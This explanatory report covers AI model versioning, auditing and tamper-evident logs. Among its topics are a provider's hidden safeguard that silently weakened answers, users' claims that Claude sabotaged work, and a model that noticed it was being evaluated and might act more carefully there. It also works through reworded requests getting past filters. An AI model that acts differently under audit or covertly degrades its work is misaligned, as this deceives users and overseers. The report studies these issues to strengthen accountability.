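In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how AI products answered questions about the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven products by late October, covering 63 close races. They took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match the wording people really use.

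In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated at least one outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that the test might not have measured the Claude that voters use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten comparable results on the web interface.

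The objection could matter a great deal. Suppose half of Claude's answers came from the developer interface, where 50% were wrong, and half from the website, where 17% were wrong. The average error rate would be about one in three, but a voter using the website would get wrong answers about half that often. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions directing people to accurate voting information as one of the company's safeguards, and such a safeguard could well make this much difference if it worked only on the website.

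If the nonprofit's results on the website were comparable, though, the objection mostly fails. Gardner gives a single error rate for each product, without separating the interfaces, so readers can't check this from her figures. An output record showing each answer's interface, model version and active safeguards would have made the dispute easy to settle. It would also have helped with Copilot. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so a later repeat of the test might have found fewer errors even if the original figure was correct.

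### Passing only for the auditor

So far, the tested and deployed systems have differed by accident or for ordinary business reasons. A company could also make them differ deliberately, behaving well only while an auditor is watching. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and limited pollution properly only during them. An AI provider could do something similar by sending requests from an auditor's account to a safer model, or switching to a cheaper configuration when the audit ends.

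Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied whether an auditor can choose questions that make later cheating impossible. In their setting, a regulator wants to know whether an algorithm approves people from two groups at different rates. Let *μ(h)* be that difference for the algorithm *h*. The auditor asks for decisions on a set of cases *S* and arrives at an estimate *m*. Afterwards, the company may switch to another algorithm *h′*, but only one that gives the same answers on every case in *S*. The audit is *manipulation-proof* with a margin of error *ε* if

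|μ(h′) − m| ≤ ε

for every algorithm *h′* that the company could switch to.

Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, and that this cutoff is one of 100 values: $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. The auditor first asks about someone with an income in the middle of that range. If the lender approves that person, the cutoff is in the lower half, and the auditor next asks about the middle of that half. Seven questions chosen this way are enough to find the exact cutoff. If the auditor also knows the incomes in both groups, they can calculate the difference in approval rates. The lender can't move the cutoff later without contradicting one of its seven answers.

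This works because the lender's rule is simple. A lender with a more flexible algorithm could memorize its seven answers, keep giving them, and treat everyone else however it liked. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Large language models are extremely flexible, so carefully chosen questions offer little protection against later changes. The guarantee also requires the company to keep to its old answers, and someone has to check that it does.

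A company that gives the auditor special answers from the start breaks a different assumption, that the auditor sees the real algorithm. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Bourrée and colleagues (2025) let the auditor use private knowledge of the correct answers. Suppose a lender's real model is accurate but approves men more often. To look fair during an audit, the lender changes some decisions, which makes them less accurate. An auditor who knows which applicants repaid their loans may notice suspiciously many mistakes. This method fails if the auditor uses a public dataset, because the lender can prepare for it. A lender can also hide a small amount of unfairness, since a few extra mistakes won't stand out.

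It is unclear how well this would work for chatbots, since their prompts often have no single correct answer. Auditors can make cheating harder more simply by paying for ordinary accounts and sending prompts that look like other people's, as Zhu and colleagues did. But auditors who need special access, such as METR with the "railfree" version of Sol, can't easily stay anonymous.

A model might also behave differently in a test without any decision by the company. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model recognizes a test and acts more carefully, its behavior can differ from its behavior in deployment even when the two configurations are identical, and a perfect version record would not reveal the difference.

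### Reconstructing one past answer

A lawsuit or an accident investigation often depends on a single answer from a model. Suppose a patient follows a chatbot's advice in March, takes too much of a painkiller and sues in the fall. The patient may have a screenshot, but it won't show the system prompt, the stored memories or the search results that the model used. An investigator needs all of these, as well as the exact conversation, the model version and the settings. To decide whether a particular change caused the bad advice, the investigator also has to ask what the model would have answered without it.

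Running the question again won't settle this, because answers vary by chance. If the company still has both configurations, however, the investigator can run each of them many times. Say that the old configuration recommends the dangerous dose 2% of the time, and that a new one with less reasoning effort recommends it 20% of the time. If the new configuration handled a share *s* of the requests that day, the probability that it wrote the patient's answer is

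P(new | dangerous answer) = 0.20s / (0.20s + 0.02(1 − s))

If each configuration handled half of the requests, this probability is 91%. If the new one handled 0.8%, the share in the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, it is 7%. In many civil cases the patient must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the same dangerous answer could lead to opposite conclusions depending on the routing. An output record would show which configuration produced the answer, while a version record that listed both would not be enough.

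Even then, the patient might have received the same advice without the change. The old configuration gave the dangerous dose a tenth as often, so roughly one in ten of the new configuration's dangerous answers would have happened anyway.

In practice, investigators can have much less to work with. In *Matter of Weber*, a family trust dispute that a New York court decided in October 2024, a financial expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what prompt he had used or say which sources Copilot had relied on. The judge used three of the court's computers to ask Copilot for the value of a similar investment, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

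Those answers are within about 0.3% of each other, and nothing suggests that Microsoft changed Copilot between the court's attempts. Randomness or different search results could explain the differences. But the judge said the variation called into question Copilot's reliability as evidence. The court could not check what the expert had done without the original prompt and output, which a record of Copilot's version on that day would not have supplied.

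Sometimes the parties dispute how typical an output was. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it showed examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results. Experts could estimate how often this happened by rerunning the prompts, but only on the configuration that was live at the time. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Such logs record what ChatGPT told people, but unless each entry identifies the configuration, experts can't use them to determine whether a later model still does the same.

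The company's own account may be the only evidence of what was running. When xAI blamed unpublished instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, outsiders could not independently check which instructions Grok had received when it wrote the posts.

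## Is it ever right to hide a change from users?

Most of the silent changes described so far were accidents, or business decisions that companies didn't think worth announcing in full. In June 2026, however, Anthropic designed a safeguard so that users wouldn't notice it. The company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. The episode shows more clearly than an accident could what a provider gains and loses by hiding a change.

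### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers check requests to Fable for risky topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.

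At launch, Anthropic's safeguards let Claude Fable answer requests about building frontier models (the most advanced AI systems), but made its answers worse. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The affected subjects included systems for training a model from scratch, software for spreading the training over many machines, and AI chip design.

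Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. The software could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the advice general. It could switch on a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA. Or it could use a *steering vector*. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, *h*. Steering adds another list, *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*:

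h′ = h + αv

Researchers often find *v* by averaging *h* over two kinds of text, such as careful and careless code, and subtracting the second average from the first. Adding *v* then pushes the model toward the first kind. Such interventions can have side effects. Anthropic's early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company describes as apparent distress in the model, though it found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

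Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers (0.03 / 0.1), or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

The company imposed the restriction because it thought Fable might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it least wanted to help were also the most willing to break that rule.

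Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it ended the secrecy, in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, so it could release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

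### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. This objection would apply just as much if the model refused openly.

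Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that Fable would get worse at the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the safeguard wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work. But a cancer researcher whom the safeguard flagged by mistake would not have known to complain, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its errors.

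Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't use a visible filter, as it did for biology and cyberattacks. He thought the inconsistency made the policy look like an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. The company's explanation, that a hidden filter was quicker to get right, could account for the inconsistency without any such motive. It is still a weak justification, because the company could have refused these requests openly and accepted more false positives, as it soon did.

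On June 10, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It revised the system card the next day. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully repair the trust.

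### A public policy with invisible effects

Anthropic disclosed the original policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Few customers would have read that page, but a handful of attentive readers started a public argument, and Anthropic backed down. If the company had left the policy out of the document, outsiders might never have discovered a safeguard that affected three requests in 10,000.

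This general disclosure was much less useful to individual users. Engineers whose training code ran slowly that week couldn't tell whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or held something back, and this included the many whose answers Anthropic had left alone. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a long and mostly favorable review of the release, argues that this was the policy's main flaw, because making users suspicious of 3% of requests would be far worse than openly switching models in 0.3% of cases. Those percentages are illustrative, but the argument is persuasive, since the hidden filter's narrowness only reassures people who trust the company's figures.

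A version record would not have helped the engineer much, because it would have listed the same safeguard for everyone. An output record that gave only the model's name would also have failed, because the weakened answers did come from Claude Fable 5. The record would also have needed to list any changes to the prompt, steering or extra weights used for each answer.

In November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Startup founder Pietro Schirano said this happened at every stage of AI research and that Claude admitted a "mistake" when he confronted it. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. According to Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026), the company said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and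 blamed some of the new complaints on overcaution.

Claude's apology is poor evidence of whether Anthropic's software had altered Schirano's answers. Drew Breunig, another startup founder, pointed out that models almost always apologize when accused, even if they made the right choice. A trustworthy record of interventions could have settled the question.

It would not have resolved every problem, because Anthropic also says it limited the progress of certain AI research abilities in Fable 5.2. Training built this limit into the model everyone uses, so users would learn nothing from a notice on individual replies. A general disclosure is appropriate here, provided people can find it.

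### Would a notice help people evade the safeguard?

The best argument for secrecy is that every visible block gives an attacker information. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the ways to reword a forbidden request. An attacker who tries 60 rewordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the blocks are visible, the attacker immediately sees which rewordings worked. If the filter secretly weakens the answers instead, the attacker must work out which three or so of the 60 answers are at full strength.

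By running the code a model writes and measuring how well it performs, a rival AI company can probably detect that the model has been secretly weakened. A student with one computer can't easily test the model's advice about training on thousands of chips, so hidden weakening may mislead the student for longer than the company it was meant to stop.

A developer can instead tell users that a request was blocked and give the general category, but keep the exact trigger secret. Anthropic does this now. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its apps show a notice after a switch and a label for the model that answered. This is honest, but attackers can still learn from the blocks, so the filter has to be broader to leave fewer gaps, and it catches more harmless requests as a result.

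Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those about frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is unlikely to stop a rival company, since 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Honest users also pay when the filter flags them by mistake.

A provider could instead cut off a competitor openly. Abraham and Bucknall recount that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in July 2025 under a clause about competing products. This works when the customer uses its real name, but according to the review of the Fable release, the hidden safeguard was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts is almost useless.

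The company could also describe a hidden safeguard to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could examine a sample of flagged requests and check whether the 0.03% figure was accurate, without revealing the triggers to attackers. But users would still receive weakened answers that looked like the best the model could produce. Customers abroad would have to trust a regulator that might favor the restriction because it served its own country's interests.

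It seems reasonable for a provider to keep the exact trigger secret, but it can do that without hiding the result. A provider that doesn't want to help can openly refuse or switch models. This leads to more false positives, but the people who get them at least know to try another model.

### Can an urgent security fix wait for an announcement?

If people are using a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, the provider shouldn't announce the fix a week ahead, because that would encourage more people to use it while it still worked. But the provider can publish a short notice when the fix goes live. The notice gives attackers little new information, since they can already see that their method has stopped working.

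Anthropic did something similar a few weeks after its reversal. It had taken Fable offline in June because of US government controls. According to *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, the company worked with the government to expand its classifiers and restored access worldwide on July 1. In the announcement, quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Anthropic said users would see a notice for each blocked request and warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A developer could plan for this without knowing the details of the jailbreak.

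The provider can publish those details later. Makers of ordinary software often wait until customers have had time to install a fix. A company that hosts its own model installs the fix itself, so the delay can usually be shorter. It may need to be longer if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models. Without a fixed deadline, though, a company could call almost any change urgent and never explain it.

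Confidential disclosure to a government would have added little in this case, because the government had helped shape the fix, and a regulator that asks for a change can't independently check it. The Algorithmic Bridge complains that neither the public nor, apparently, Anthropic had any say in how cautious the new classifier should be.

### Are prompts and routing rules trade secrets?

A company may have spent months refining its system prompt or its rules for choosing which model answers, and publishing these would help competitors copy them. But it can tell a user which model answered without revealing why it chose that model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how API responses name the model that answered and, when a fallback has run, list each attempt. Anthropic does not publish its default routing rules for each model.

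A company could publish a commitment to a secret prompt now and reveal the text after, say, a year. The commitment includes a secret random number, which matters most for short entries. Without it, a competitor could uncover a reasoning setting with five possible values by hashing all five and checking which hash matched.

The commitment would not prove that the model ever received that text, or that it received no other instructions. A dishonest company could commit to ten different prompts and later reveal whichever one looked best, unless a public log tied each commitment to a particular change. It could also refuse to reveal anything, so a contract or law would have to require it to reveal the prompt. Even then, a patient who gets bad advice in March would have to wait until the following March to learn which instructions the company says it used.

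### Do announcements spoil experiments?

Providers often compare two settings by giving them to different groups of users. If people know that their group gets less reasoning, they may rate the same answers lower. Many medical trials handle a similar problem by telling participants that they might get a placebo, but not whether they did until the trial ends. A provider could likewise announce that an experiment is running, say what it might change, and tell users afterward which group they were in. It could commit at the start to a list of who is in each group, so that it couldn't secretly move people later to improve the result.

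This works less well if a company is always running experiments, because a permanent notice that "some settings may vary" would tell users almost nothing. Trial participants also agree to take part, while most chatbot users would probably never see the notice. Letting people opt out would help, but if professional users opted out more often, the results might represent them poorly. Someone who has acted on a bad medical answer gains little from learning a month later that it came from an experiment. For medical questions, a company should probably test a weaker setting on volunteers.

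### Would anyone read all these notices?

A large provider might change something every day, and people soon stop reading daily notices. Many Claude Code users kept the lower default effort in 2026 even though Anthropic had shown them a dialog about it. A provider could instead attach a machine-readable record to every reply and notify people only of important changes.

But the record has to be easy to find. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code noted a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and sometimes handed over to Opus halfway through. Once the testers had separated the results, they found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those it had passed to Opus. Part of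 that gap may reflect which tasks the filters flagged. If the model had been secretly weakened instead, the testers could not have separated the two groups.

Someone also has to decide which changes are important enough to require a notice. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist numerical thresholds, because these would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce the flexibility that silent updates give them. They also expect regulators and companies to keep negotiating over the thresholds and reporting deadlines.

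Even a strict threshold depends on the company knowing what a change will do, and Anthropic did not foresee the harm from Claude Code's word limit. A dated record of every change avoids this problem because nobody has to predict each change's effects.

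## How does a tamper-evident record of versions work?

A company can easily edit a changelog on its own website. If it is sued over an answer its model gave in March, it might want to change the March entries, and readers would notice only if somebody had kept a copy. A *tamper-evident log* is a list that the operator can add to, but outsiders can detect any later change or deletion. Web browsers have relied on such logs for about a decade, and the same mathematics works for a list of model changes.

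### What a version record contains

A version record needs a field for each part of the serving configuration, because a company can change one part without changing the others. In the table, a *salted hash* is the simple commitment described earlier, a hash of some data combined with a secret random number (the salt).

| Field | What the provider enters | A past change that would have altered it |
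|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weight files, in the number format the servers load | The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 |
| System prompt | Salted hash of the text | Claude Code's word limit |
| Filters and routing rules | Salted hash of the filter models, thresholds and rules | The broader Fable classifier of July 2026 |
| Reasoning settings | Default effort and any limits | ChatGPT's lowered Extended thinking in January 2026 |
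| Sampling rule | Settings, and a hash of the code that applies them | The August 2025 update that made Claude drop likely tokens |
| Serving code | Hash of the software around the model | The Claude Code update that kept deleting old reasoning |

The entry also names the model and the product, since Claude Code can change while the API stays the same. The provider signs the whole entry, so it can't later deny having written it.

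Each entry has a start time and an end time. Nobody can edit an entry once it is in the log, so the provider records the end time by adding a second entry that closes the first. The log should also record when each entry arrived. If OpenAI had logged the lowered Extended thinking setting only when it explained the change, the entry would have had a start time of January 10 and an arrival time of February 4, so anyone could have seen that it was 25 days late.

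The last field is the share of traffic. A provider that tests a new prompt on a tenth of its users would have two open entries, one for 90% of requests and one for 10%. Planned shares can be wrong, as Anthropic's were in August 2025, so the provider should also log the shares it measures, perhaps every hour. Without the measured shares, an investigator can't calculate the probability that a particular configuration produced a disputed answer.

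Camargo proposes a compact version of such a record, in which the provider signs five values together:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

*H* is the hash function, *θ* the weights, *I* the rules that steer or filter the output, *S* the sampling settings, *C* the serving code and *t* the time. In a longer list, Camargo adds hashes of the system prompt and the search setup. Neither the formula nor the longer list includes the share of traffic each configuration receives, so neither would help much when two configurations are live at once.

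The accuracy of these fields depends on how they are filled in. An engineer who writes the entry by hand will record the intended change, while software that hashes the files as the servers load them can also record accidental changes. When xAI accidentally restored old instructions to Grok in July 2025, a handwritten entry would probably have left them out, but an automatic one would have contained an unexpected hash.

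A hash shows that a field changed but not by how much. Fixing a typo in the system prompt changes the hash as much as adding an instruction to recommend the company's own products. For weights, the provider can get more detail by hashing the file in pieces. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) describes a working prototype that hashes each tensor (a named block of weights) separately, so someone comparing two copies of a model can find the block that differs. A company with a closed model might not want to publish all these hashes, because their number would reveal something about the model's design. It could publish one hash that covers them all and show the rest to an inspector.

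### What an output record contains

An output record covers a single answer. It contains the hash of the version record that was supposedly in force, the time, and salted hashes of the reply and of everything the model received, including stored memories and search results. It should also list any changes the provider made for that answer only, such as switching models or adding a steering vector. The provider signs the record and sends it to the user as a receipt.

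The salt is what keeps the conversation private. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can take two painkillers together, and it answers "Yes". Anyone could work out such a short answer from a plain hash, so the provider picks a random 256-bit number *r* and records

c = H(r, reply)

To test a guess about the reply, an outsider would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The provider sends *r* to the patient along with the reply. If she later sues, she can give both to the court. The court can then recompute *c*, which would reveal whether she had changed the "Yes" to something worse or the company had changed it to "No".

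The provider can also delete the conversation and its copy of the salt *r* without changing the log. The number left in the log is meaningless to anyone who doesn't have both the text and the salt. The patient can still prove what the chatbot told her if she kept her copies of both. If she lost them, the text can't be recovered from the record, so when a company deletes everything quickly, investigators must rely on what users save.

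It makes sense to hash each part of the input separately, with its own salt. The patient could then reveal her question without revealing the rest of the conversation, and the company could show a judge its system prompt without showing it to the patient.

An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes a similar scheme, in which providers would sign each output together with information about the model that produced it. The threats it lists include providers switching to a weaker model without telling customers. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, so a draft has no official standing.

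### Eight entries and one fingerprint

The log needs a single fingerprint that depends on all the entries and their order, because a provider that only signs each entry could still delete one or sign a replacement. The usual way to make this fingerprint is with a *Merkle tree*.

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighboring pairs together, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, is left:

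```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing one letter in entry 3 would change h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root.

Now suppose a journalist has a copy of entry 3 and wants to check that it is in the log. She doesn't need the other seven entries. The operator sends her three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes her own copy to get h3 and then calculates

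- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the published root, this *inclusion proof* shows that entry 3 is in the log exactly as she has it. To fool her with a different entry, the operator would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which isn't feasible.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. When the log had four entries, its root was h1234. Someone who saved that root needs only one more hash, h5678, to check the log when it has eight entries. They calculate H(h1234, h5678) and compare the result with the new root. If the operator had since rewritten entry 2, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to h1234, and no value of h5678 would make the result match the new root.

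The proof is this short because four is a power of two. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example where a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. They also specify that the operator puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The diagram leaves out these prefixes.

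Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A company that changed something ten times a day would need almost 290 years to make that many version records, so this efficiency matters mainly for output records. A large provider could put the hashes of each minute's answers in a separate tree and enter only that tree's root in the public log.

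### Different histories for different people

These proofs work only if someone other than the provider also has the root. Otherwise, the provider could rewrite entry 3, quickly recompute the tree and present the new root as the original. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a log for the tools that language models use. For this reason, its guarantee holds only if the operator gives the roots to outsiders.

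A provider that publishes its roots can still commit a more elaborate fraud, the *split-view attack*. Suppose it runs its own log and keeps two trees, one that it shows to a regulator and one that it shows to customers. Entry 3 gives the reasoning effort as high in the regulator's tree and as medium in the customers' tree. Each tree has its own root, and all the inclusion and consistency proofs work within each tree. The regulator and the customers would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would then be very strong evidence against the operator, because nobody else should have the key that signed them.

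People can't be relied on to compare roots, so some logs use *witnesses*, independent organizations that store the last root they saw from each log. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends the witness its new root and a consistency proof from the previous one. The witness checks the log's signature and the proof, saves the new root, and returns its own signature with the time. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign. A witness keeps only one root per log, so a university or a newspaper could do this for many AI companies on a small computer.

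One witness can't rule out a split view, in which the log shows one history to one witness and a different history to another. A witness's signature means only that "none has been presented to the witness", according to a reply on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a logging project.

Requiring several signatures fixes this. Suppose there are five witnesses and people accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If people require *M* signatures from *N* witnesses, a split view needs at least 2*M* − *N* dishonest witnesses. Requiring four out of five raises that number from one to three, but then the log can't get a new root accepted when two witnesses are offline.

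The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. The transparency.dev article *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians around the world run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines built for this job. But one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, which the article acknowledges would be stronger with more organizations involved. A flaw in the devices' shared software could affect all 15, so they offer less protection than 15 witnesses from different suppliers would.

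The witness protocol also has a gap. Its specification still lists as unfinished the part that ensures people who read a log's entries get the same up-to-date view as people who rely on them. Without that part, an operator could show an AI company's critics last week's log, which would be consistent but lack the newest change.

### How the web got its logs

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate stating that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false ones. Someone used one of them, for Google's domains, to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted that certificate because DigiNotar's signature was valid, and for weeks Google didn't know it existed.

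Engineers at Google began working on a remedy that year. Under *Certificate Transparency*, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs built as Merkle trees. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. This makes a false certificate hard to use secretly, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during internal testing. Further investigation found 187 certificates that Symantec had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Symantec had itself logged the google.com certificate because Google's browser, Chrome, had recently begun to require logging for certificates of that type.

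The system works because browsers enforce it. If a certificate doesn't come with signed promises from approved logs to include it, the browser shows a warning instead of the website. Chrome extended this requirement to all new certificates in April 2018, and Apple and Firefox have similar rules. No bank would buy a certificate that triggers the warning, so certificate authorities have to participate to stay in business. Laurie and colleagues say this was the intention from the start.

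Certificate Transparency has not eliminated the split-view problem. Laurie and colleagues say that a misbehaving log could show different views to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, still considers the system vulnerable to this attack. Browsers reduce the risk by asking for promises from more than one log, but that is weaker than having witnesses check every root.

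### Does AI have anything like the browser?

An AI equivalent would be a program that displays an answer only if it comes with a receipt pointing to a logged version record. Providers would find it hard to leave a version out of the log, because receipts for its answers would have no record to point to. The program would work only with providers that issue receipts.

A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to introduce than the browser rule. Browsers stand between websites and their visitors, and the companies that make them usually don't issue certificates, though Google does both. With chatbots, the company that serves the model usually makes the app too. OpenAI could program the ChatGPT app to reject answers without receipts, but users would have to trust OpenAI to enforce the rule against itself. Apple comes closest to the browser model with its own AI servers, since its devices send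 data only to servers whose hardware attests that they are running publicly logged software.

The penalty also differs because a model is harder to replace than a certificate. A website that loses its certificate can get another the same day, often for free, so Chrome's rule did little harm to honest websites. A developer who has built a product around GPT-6 Astra can't get that model from another supplier. If the only alternative is no answer, most people will accept an unlogged one.

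Some users reach models through independent companies such as OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, which could require receipts from the providers they list. A national health service could put the same condition in its contracts. None of these organizations alone has the power over AI companies that Chrome had over certificate authorities. But a health service wouldn't have to convince the whole market, because a provider that built the system for one large customer could offer it to others at little extra cost.

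### What exists in 2026

The most mature tools are for signing models that people download. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that can sign a model of any size or format. The program hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can use the program to recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, said that NVIDIA's model catalog was adopting it.

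Signing a model makes it harder for an attacker to replace it with a malicious copy. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists such replacement among the main risks of open models. Whether the signature is also part of a tamper-evident record depends on how the developer signs the model. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, signing with Sigstore, a free signing service, adds an entry to a public append-only log, and the program checks an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. Developers can also sign with an ordinary key of their own. That signature still protects the file, but if a developer signs two different files as "version 2" and gives them to different people, no public log has to contain both.

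These tools do little for people who use a model over the internet, because those users never receive the weights to hash. A hosting company could use the tools to check that it had loaded the real Llama, but its customers would have to trust the company. The weights are also only one field of a version record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues for signing more information about models, and the signing program's documentation mentions a plan to include model cards (summaries of a model's properties).

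The IETF's work on supply chains would suit version records better. Its SCITT standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. A company signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service checks who signed it, adds it to a log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof, which anyone can later check offline.

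An AI company could use SCITT almost unchanged. If every statement about a model had the same subject line, customers could find the model's whole history in one search. Birkholz and colleagues' examples of statements include notices that a product has reached the end of its life or redirects to a newer version, as happened to gemini-2.5-pro. A company that wants to keep a statement private can submit a hash instead of the text. A company can also register the same statement with several services to avoid relying on one.

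SCITT is a design for such logs, however, and does not require AI companies to use one. The standard interface for submitting statements was still a draft in May 2026 (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*).

Two companies publish some of their system prompts. In August 2024, Anthropic began listing dated prompts for its Claude apps on its website. This is much more informative than a hash because people can read the instructions. But the list is an ordinary web page, so Anthropic could edit an old prompt, and only someone with an archived copy would notice.

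xAI's prompts for Grok are on GitHub, which uses the version-control program Git. Each change in Git includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes the hash of every later entry. Anyone who downloaded the earlier history could detect this. But xAI could still replace the public history with a rewritten one, and no witness would refuse to sign it. Git also lets the person making a change choose its date.

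| Record | What it covers | Could the publisher rewrite it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing with Sigstore | Downloadable weights | Very hard, because signings go into a public log |
| Model signing with an ordinary key | Downloadable weights | It could sign a second version without listing it |
| SCITT service | Any statement a company submits | Very hard, if outsiders compare roots |
| xAI's prompts on GitHub | Some of Grok's instructions | Only if nobody has kept a copy |
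| Anthropic's prompt page | Some of the Claude apps' instructions | Only if nobody has archived the page |
| Ordinary changelogs | Whatever the company mentions | Only if nobody has archived the page |

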